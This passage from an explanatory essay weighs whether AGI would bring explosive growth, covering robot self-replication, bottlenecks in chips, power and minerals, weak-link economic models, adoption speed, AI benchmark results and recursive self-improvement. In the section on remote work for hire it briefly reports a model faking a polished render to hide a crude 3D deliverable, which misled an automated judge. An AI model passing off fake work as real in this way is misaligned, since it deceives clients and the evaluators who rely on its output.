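Smith suggests that AI could change this. A refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would combine the recordings and propose small improvements. Many would fail, but the plant would keep the ones that worked and quickly try more. He stresses that this would take only a computer's ability to handle huge amounts of data very fast, not superhuman intelligence.

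The idea is plausible, but it would help some factories much more than others. An American refinery can record only its own workers, who don't know the Chinese tricks, so the AI would have to rediscover those by trial and error. This could be quick in a refinery, where a chemist can change a flow and measure the result the same day. A mirror that takes months to make allows far fewer trials. Zeiss has good reason to keep its recordings private, so it might improve as fast as the companies trying to catch up.

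### Machines that build machines

Tools take a long time to build partly because building them requires human workers, who can't be manufactured. If AGI could run robots, and those robots could build more robots and the factories to make them, the number of workers could grow exponentially. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, and expect it to happen in three stages.

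1. *AI directs human workers.* AI plans the work and tells people how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar think physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
2. *Robots replace human workers.* Automated factories build more automated factories. With present technology, they estimate that the whole system could double about once a year.
3. *Very small machines build things atom by atom.* By comparison with living things, they think such machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

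How long it takes to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion depends heavily on the doubling time, because this 100,000-fold increase requires about 16.6 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time from 10,000 robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 6 months | 8 years |
| 1 year at first, then 20% less each time | 5 years |

If the number of robots doubled every three years, Hosu and Kelly would be right for most of a lifetime. Even if it doubled every year, there would be only about ten million robots after the first decade, twice the number of industrial robots that factories use today, but the total would grow about a hundredfold over the next seven years.

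The last row comes from the experience curve, or Wright's law. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that each time an aircraft factory doubled the total number of planes it had built, the labour needed per plane fell by about 20%. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to improve similarly, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. With a 20% improvement each time, the seventeenth doubling would take ten days.

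That takes the law far beyond what Wright measured, which was labour, not the time it takes to copy a whole industry. Ordinary concrete also needs about four weeks to reach its full design strength. So a ten-day doubling would need the technology of the third stage. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, which shows that very fast copying is physically possible, but an industry would also have to copy things bacteria don't make, such as computer chips. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the natural resource limits that might prevent them.

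Superintelligence might shift this curve without making it steeper. In an online discussion of the forecast, one of the forecasters guessed that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each robot it built. If people could get the doubling time down to a month after building 100 billion robots, a superintelligence could do it after 10 billion. Its lead would stay at 3.3 doublings.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

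The most detailed case for a one-year doubling is Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses government statistics. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started with the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters buy. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He treated robots and chips as two more products the economy can make, then used a method from John von Neumann to find how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to expand.

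A simplified version with a single product shows the logic. Suppose machines and buildings worth K produce a surplus of Y per year, after paying for materials and replacing what wears out. If the owners put a share s of the surplus into more machines and buildings, then

doubling time in years = 0.69 × K / (s × Y)

If all of the surplus is reinvested (s = 1), the annual surplus has to be 69% of the capital for the economy to double in a year. Today s is small because new factories are no use without workers. Binder says people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robot workers, owners could reinvest nearly all of the surplus. He finds that the economy would double in 20 months if they reinvested half, which is consistent with about ten months if they reinvested all of it. Even with construction delays, the doubling time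 would be well under two years.

The calculation needs no new science, so the objection that experiments take time doesn't apply. It measures goods rather than money, so it isn't a forecast of economic growth in the usual sense. It is conservative in some ways, because it assumes robots would keep using methods designed for people in 2017.

But it describes how fast a robot economy grows once it exists. Growth is much slower in Binder's model of the transition, because there are hardly any robots at first and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Total output takes several years to double. Electricity takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

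He also has to assume that AGI could do nearly all the physical work. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, because everyone doing the other 19 could move to that one. This requires that they can learn the remaining task. Most could learn to sweep floors, but an accountant who lost their job could not learn to polish mirrors at Zeiss in a year, and perhaps nobody could teach it.

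Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and that machines have lacked only a mind to control them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for half a century, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook.

### Robot production in 2026

Tesla's experience suggests that the hardware isn't ready, at least for robots with human hands. In October 2026 Elon Musk said the company had started early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a line designed to make a million a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expected to take at least a year to reach that rate. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Musk also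 said the AI was unfinished, and he wanted to be sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month.

Binder's argument depends heavily on how long robots last. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that lasted only 30 days would do $21,600 worth of work and lose money, even if its repairs and computing were free.

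A month earlier, Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, and its suppliers couldn't keep up (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). From 500 a week, production would have to grow fortyfold to reach the target. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

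Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robots worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry group put China's shipments at over 40,000. Company figures are firmer. Unitree, one of the largest makers, reported building 5,716 humanoids in 2025, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) puts the company's total at around 18,000 by August 2026.

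Even the lowest estimate implies that production has more than doubled in a year. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) put the 2025 total at about 16,000 robots, with production doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

The number of robots already doing useful work is growing more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At the forecast growth rate, annual installations would take nearly ten years to double. But most of these robots repeat a fixed set of movements, and demand for machines that could do any manual job would be far greater.

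Denain and Rivière looked at what happened when wars suddenly raised demand for other complicated products. The last column below is calculated from their growth figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
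| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

So people have doubled the output of difficult products in less than a year without AGI, by taking workers, steel and factories from other uses. American car plants could switch to making tanks and aircraft, but an economy can't double everything by switching. To keep doubling output, robots would also have to expand the mines, steelworks and power stations. The wartime record therefore makes the first few years of a robot boom believable, but it is little evidence about whether output could double a seventeenth time.

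The part most likely to limit production of humanoid robots is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A basic humanoid needs about six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Tesla's production line alone would need twice that supply at full capacity. Reducers aren't fundamentally hard to make, since they don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do, so increasing the supply depends on investment. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped.

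New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If highly capable robots caused demand to surge at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. These estimates leave out robots that build robots, and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. They are a reasonable guide to the early stages of the expansion, but may be too low for the later ones.

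### Chips and electricity

Computing capacity for AI already doubles every seven months, faster than Binder's robot economy would grow. But chips are a small part of the economy, and chipmakers can expand by outbidding other buyers for materials and staff.

Even so, they are struggling to keep up. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The most advanced chips also depend on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using the Zeiss mirrors. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. More investment can ease both problems, but new memory plants take years to build, and tacit knowledge can't be created with money alone.

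Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly than the supply of chips. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA projects that this will roughly double to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. AI use can grow much faster than its electricity use, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. However, newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question.

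The agency kept its 2030 projection close to the previous year's, despite booming investment, because of supply shortages. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging among the constraints on data centres.

The United States has plenty of fuel and sunshine, so its delays are mostly about investment and permission. The business association Advanced Energy United (2026) reports that a typical project spent 60 months in the queue to connect to the grid in 2025, compared with 20 months in 2005. These were mainly power plants and batteries, and a company can build a large solar farm in much less than 60 months. Many projects in the queue were never likely to go ahead. In 2025 developers withdrew requests for more than 750 gigawatts, according to Lawrence Berkeley National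 Laboratory figures published by the American Public Power Association. For comparison, all the country's power plants have a total capacity of roughly 1,300 gigawatts.

The rules for connecting data centres are also unsettled. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, planned to cut power during shortages to big new users that hadn't brought matching new generation. Federal regulators rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to assess new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). AGI could do the engineering studies for such a review much faster, but it could not settle which powers belong to the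 states.

Some companies are avoiding the queue for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power plants, but this may not be faster. The IEA calculates that a data centre has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, in case something breaks down, and turbine makers already had a surge of orders in 2025. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

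Binder accepts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because the robots could go to whichever state or country allowed them. That is a fair reply for robot factories, though that state or country would still need a grid, ports and suppliers.

### Minerals and heat

Rare earths could be in short supply long before they run out. Suppose each humanoid robot needs three kilograms of magnets, 30% of which is the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. A billion robots would then need 900,000 tonnes of the two metals. The US Geological Survey put the world's rare-earth reserves at more than 90 million tonnes and 2024 mine production at 390,000 tonnes. If the two metals make up about a fifth of each, the robots would need about 5% of the two metals' reserves but more than 11 years of their production at the 2024 rate.

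Investment could raise rare earth production, but supply also depends on China's permission, because China does most of the refining. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Musk said this was affecting Optimus. An American AGI could not have obtained those licences through better robotics research, though it might have designed a motor that needs fewer of those metals.

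Binder finds that minerals in general would not stop the growth, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without making much difference. He expects oil to run short after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years at today's costs.

Heat is a stricter limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts. After six doublings it would use 1,280 terawatts, or 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If that energy came from nuclear power, the heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but the panels would have to cover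 around a fifth of all land.

Energy use on Earth could grow about sixtyfold before reaching this limit, which no investment or permit can change. Moving machines into space would allow further growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit in six years. If it doubled every five years, like the electricity use of data centres, it would take thirty.

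## The economy: weak links and slow adoption

To describe limits like gearboxes, grid connections and rare earths in general terms, economists treat an economy's output as the result of many tasks and ask how far an abundance of one can make up for a shortage of another. If it can't make up for much, the scarcest tasks, called weak links, limit total output. Some economists expect weak links to keep growth modest for decades even if AGI makes thinking almost free.

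The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about σ% more thinking for each unit of physical work. The standard formula for two inputs, here intelligence I and physical work P, is

output = (a × I^ρ + (1 − a) × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

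and a is the weight on intelligence. Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

One unit of each input gives an output of 1. As intelligence (I) grows without limit, 0.5/I shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited intelligence only doubles output. This is Amdahl's formula again, applied to a project in which half the work is thinking.

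If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5√I + 0.5√P)², which grows without limit as I increases. Physical work stays at one unit throughout the table.

| σ | 10 units of intelligence | 100 units | 10,000 units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

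If σ is above 1, an economy could produce some output with no physical work. That is absurd for bread but less so for business meetings, where a video call can replace a flight.

### Models with weak links

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this idea to explain how a century of automation could leave growth fairly steady. American farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employ under 2% now, although they grow far more food. Food has become so cheap that another leap in farming would add little to total output, and most spending has moved to services harder to improve, such as nursing and teaching. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the 2017 model, machines can take over nearly every task without growth speeding up, but growth can explode if they take over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

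Charles Jones has since put numbers on weak links with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start by imagining that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and that nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all work that can be done remotely on a computer at a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they use, and by 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output would be 3.4 times as high.

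These gains are large enough to refute the claim that AGI would be useless, even if they seem small for infinite productivity. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual American growth, which has averaged about 2% for 150 years.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with machines moving into new tasks as they improve. To set the pace of automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic". They conclude that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth.

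If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth creeps up from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. (Real incomes can't become infinite, so at that point the model has left out whatever would stop them.)

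Even the slow scenario is heading somewhere dramatic. Its long-run growth rate is

F × n / (1 − F)

where n is population growth and F is the strength of the feedback from output to new ideas and automation, and back to output. Jones and Tonetti estimate F at 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, that gives 19% a year, but the economy approaches this rate extremely slowly. At an F of 0.9 the rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth explodes. A modest error in reading the history of automation could therefore change the long-run forecast completely.

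In the survey article *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the article as a strong case for modest effects in the medium term.

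AI companies expect far larger effects, far sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap to how seriously each camp takes weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because it thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. That is a reasonable objection to the slow scenario in particular, which extrapolates from technologies like combine harvesters and spreadsheets, none of which came close to AGI.

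### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu split the economy into work done purely by processing information and work that needs a body. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because arms can only move so fast. Similarly, an AI can write a perfect lesson plan, but children learn much better with a teacher in the room, as schools found during the pandemic.

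Their model also predicts that AI will at first make physical workers more valuable, since each will have more cheap intellectual work to draw on. Later, people who have lost office jobs will move into physical ones and push wages down. Depending on the values assumed, wages may rise and then fall, so wage gains in the first decade would be weak evidence about wages in the second.

Kording expects the effect of AI to be "significant yet bounded", but admits that other settings of the model produce a singularity or almost no effect. The result depends on how easily virtual services can replace physical ones, and he complains that nobody is measuring this.

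### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising to more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They thought the odds were about even that widespread automation would cause it by 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument starts from the same point as Noah Smith's, that investment can produce artificial workers as well as machines. If an economy with such workers doubles all its inputs, output should double with unchanged technology. But doubling the inputs to research also improves technology. In the idea production function, the long-run effect depends on λ/(1 − φ), which they take to be about 0.32 based on evidence from Bloom and his colleagues. That raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32 = 1.25, so doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5. The economy can then double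 its inputs again in less time, and growth keeps accelerating.

This still works if land or minerals limit production somewhat, because doubling the machines and artificial workers has to raise output by only about 60%, before any improvement in technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could speed up without any new ideas. They estimated in 2023 that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as well as a brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add artificial workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. If the true figure is ten times higher than they assumed, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. Hardware is getting cheaper, which helps, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

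Their last argument applies even if people keep some of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise in output because it leaves the remaining tasks with the workers and equipment they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they move everyone else into those tasks too, which multiplies the inputs there by ten. The table gives the rise in output under each assumption.

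| Tasks AI can't do | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.5× | 2.3× | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 10% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 5% | 20× | 400× | 3.6× | 72× |

The truth probably lies in between. A laid-off accountant could learn to help in a kindergarten fairly soon, but would need years of training to rewire a house safely.

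The choice of σ matters even more. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.87, automating 90% of tasks would raise output almost five-million-fold even if no workers moved to the remaining tasks, so the formula isn't reliable at that extreme. Both estimates also cover replacing workers with machines in general, rather than replacing physical work with thinking.

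A hundredfold rise in output counts as explosive growth if it takes less than about 18 years, but over 80 years it amounts to only 6% a year.

### Who does the physical work

Much of the disagreement depends on whether machines will eventually do the physical tasks too. In the two-input formula, doubling both intelligence and physical work doubles output at any value of σ, so output has a ceiling only while physical work stays scarce. If robots can build more robots, that scarcity ends, and even the weak-link models predict explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow progress in robotics among the more compelling reasons to doubt their own forecast.

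One of Kording's readers objected that if robots mainly lack good control software, as Binder also thinks, better AI should speed up robotics almost as much as it speeds up thinking. Tesla's trouble making durable robot hands suggests that software isn't the only problem, but this hardware problem is unlikely to limit robotics permanently.

Some tasks might stay with people for other reasons. Jones and Tonetti list calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A robot might calm the patient well, but it could not replace a professional athlete, however well it played, because the audience wants to watch people. In their model, if even 5% of essential tasks stayed with people permanently, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. That would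 be slower than today's growth, but it would come only after a long boom had made everyone much richer.

An audience's taste for human athletes probably can't hold back the output of steel and medicine. In the formula, a task is essential if the economy can't produce anything without it, and an economy without professional football would still produce most things.

### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

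Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also predicts change over decades, but for reasons to do with organisations. They separate four things that people tend to run together:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as language models.
- *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods.
- *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
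- *Diffusion* is the wider spread of the technology into use, which may require changes to firms, habits and laws.

The development of AI methods, the development of products and adoption by users each have a limit on how fast they can advance. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the pace of change would still depend on how quickly people develop products and adopt them.

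Products take longer to develop when their mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar loop, in which cars drive, collect data and improve, but it has taken them more than two decades because they can't let unsafe cars learn on public roads. Hospitals also have reason to be careful. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

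The main example in the case for slow adoption is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts, and its machines had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took new buildings, new training, more independence for workers, and a lot of trial and error in one industry after another.

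### Whether AI could spread faster

Unlike an electric motor, AGI could redesign a factory, because it could do the work of the engineers and managers who spent those 40 years working out how to use motors. It could study how a firm operates, rewrite the firm's software to suit itself, train the staff, and pass the lessons on to its copies in other firms. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

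AGI could also spread through new firms. Someone could start an accountancy firm with AI doing nearly all the work and no old habits to change. If it charged a tenth of the usual price, established firms would have to adapt quickly or lose their clients.

This seems right for accountancy, translation and software, where a new firm needs little beyond computers and customers. It is less convincing for hospitals, railways and power companies, which need licences, buildings and public trust before they can serve anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that privacy rules and commercial secrecy stop AI companies from pooling what they learn, and that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. A new firm would lack that knowledge too.

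Governments could deliberately slow the spread of AI, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could do so for long. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. This shows that a country has trouble keeping a valuable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence about restrictions on AI use at home, because a hospital that broke the rules would be easy to find.

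### Remote work for hire

The gap between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy became much wider in 2026. The best measure of what AI can do is probably the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which tests AI agents on real freelance jobs, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. It covers 240 projects, for which clients had paid $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

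The best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next best models in its comparison.

Part of the earlier rise came from better set-ups. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. Human judges are still needed. An automated judge rated two of the newer models two to three times too highly, apparently because it couldn't use the professional software well enough to find the faults. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the crude 3D model behind it would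 easily see the flaw.

Large gains on the index may have had little economic effect so far because a mostly unreliable worker isn't worth hiring. The average project cost $600. Suppose an AI attempt costs $150, the spending limit the Center set for most Fable 5 projects, and the client hires a person whenever the attempt fails. The expected cost is

$150 + (1 − success rate) × $600

Trying the AI first costs $655 on average at a success rate of 15.8%, which is more than hiring the person straight away, and $502 at 41.3%. It saves money once the success rate passes 25%, or 35% if checking the result costs $60. On these assumptions, a sensible client would not have used AI while its success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, and would have started only in the autumn of 2026.

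Whole jobs are harder for AI than projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, returned to Epoch AI's office tasks with six models, and none met the standard for employees. The business professor Ethan Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for work on a computer, but he points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most actual jobs, which makes the other tasks weak links in those jobs.

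### Productivity, adoption and employment

Official statistics show much smaller changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew by nearly 3% in 2024, compared with an average of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The 2024 growth was about the same as the US rate around 2000, when companies were adopting the internet, and AI can't explain most of it. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it.

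Businesses took up AI more slowly than individuals did. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 10% two years later. AI barely affected overall employment, and American unemployment stayed between 4% and 4.6% through 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor do note heavy job losses in a few occupations, such as translation and copywriting.

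These figures predate the biggest gains on the Remote Labor Index, so they can't show what Fable 5.2 will do. But firms were already leaving much of what models could do unused. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* finds a wide gap between the tasks language models could in theory help with and the tasks people actually use Claude for. In computing and mathematical jobs, models could in theory help with 94% of tasks.

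Productivity statistics are also too noisy to quickly confirm or rule out the small effects some economists predict for AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 0.7 points. American productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so it would take many years of data to tell which forecast was right.

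### A bottleneck or a delay

Kelly and Hosu could cite these statistics as support, but so could someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s. Suppose, for example, that AI makes another 1% of today's tasks almost free each year, σ is 0.5, and workers move freely into the tasks that remain. If a fraction f of the tasks remains, output is 1/f² times its starting level.

| Year | Tasks left for people at the end of the year | Growth from AI that year |
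|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2% |
| 51 | 49% | 4% |
| 81 | 19% | 11% |
| 91 | 9% | 23% |
| 96 | 4% | 56% |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but most of the growth comes at the end, when the last weak links disappear. If AI can never do the other half of the tasks, growth from AI stops after year 50, but the statistics up to that year are identical. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in their slow scenario, where futures with and without permanent weak links look alike for 75 years.

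Growth doesn't have to speed up even if automation never stops. If AI took over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth would stay at 2%, even after 300 years, when people would do only 5% of today's tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones had this kind of future in mind. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

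Evidence from individual firms might show sooner than national statistics whether slow adoption or a bottleneck explains AI's small effect on the economy. If companies that adopt AI thoroughly become several times as productive as their competitors, the main cause is slow adoption. If they gain little, a bottleneck is more likely, although firms may also gain little because they have not reorganized their work around AI. A factory owner who installed an electric motor in 1900 but kept the old shafts and belts would have gained little, and might reasonably have concluded that power was not what held the factory back.

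## Self-improvement: whether it removes the limits

Existing figures for trial lengths, simulation speeds and robot output describe what people can do with today's tools and AI. Critics of the limited-impact argument reply that these figures could go out of date soon after AGI arrives, because AI systems that do AI research could keep producing better AI systems.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control.

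Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would continue at the same speed. If each step is much harder than the last, progress could become very slow, as Naam expected. In 2013 Yudkowsky recast the problem as one of returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its existing intelligence for research. Later writers have tried to estimate these returns.

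### When progress speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a scenario in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Such an explosion would not have to wait for new chip factories.

Davidson argues that the outcome depends on m, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, so once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the research workforce.

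Suppose m is 2. One doubling of software then takes only 41% more total effort, and each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working, so it takes 1.41/2 = 71% as long. If m is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the one before. Twice the workforce then takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/m − 1)

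times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| m | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 | 24 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 1,023 years |

So progress speeds up if m is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The last row is Naam's case, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. In the idea production function, m is the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate at about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. An explosion would require ideas in AI software to be much easier to find than ideas in general.

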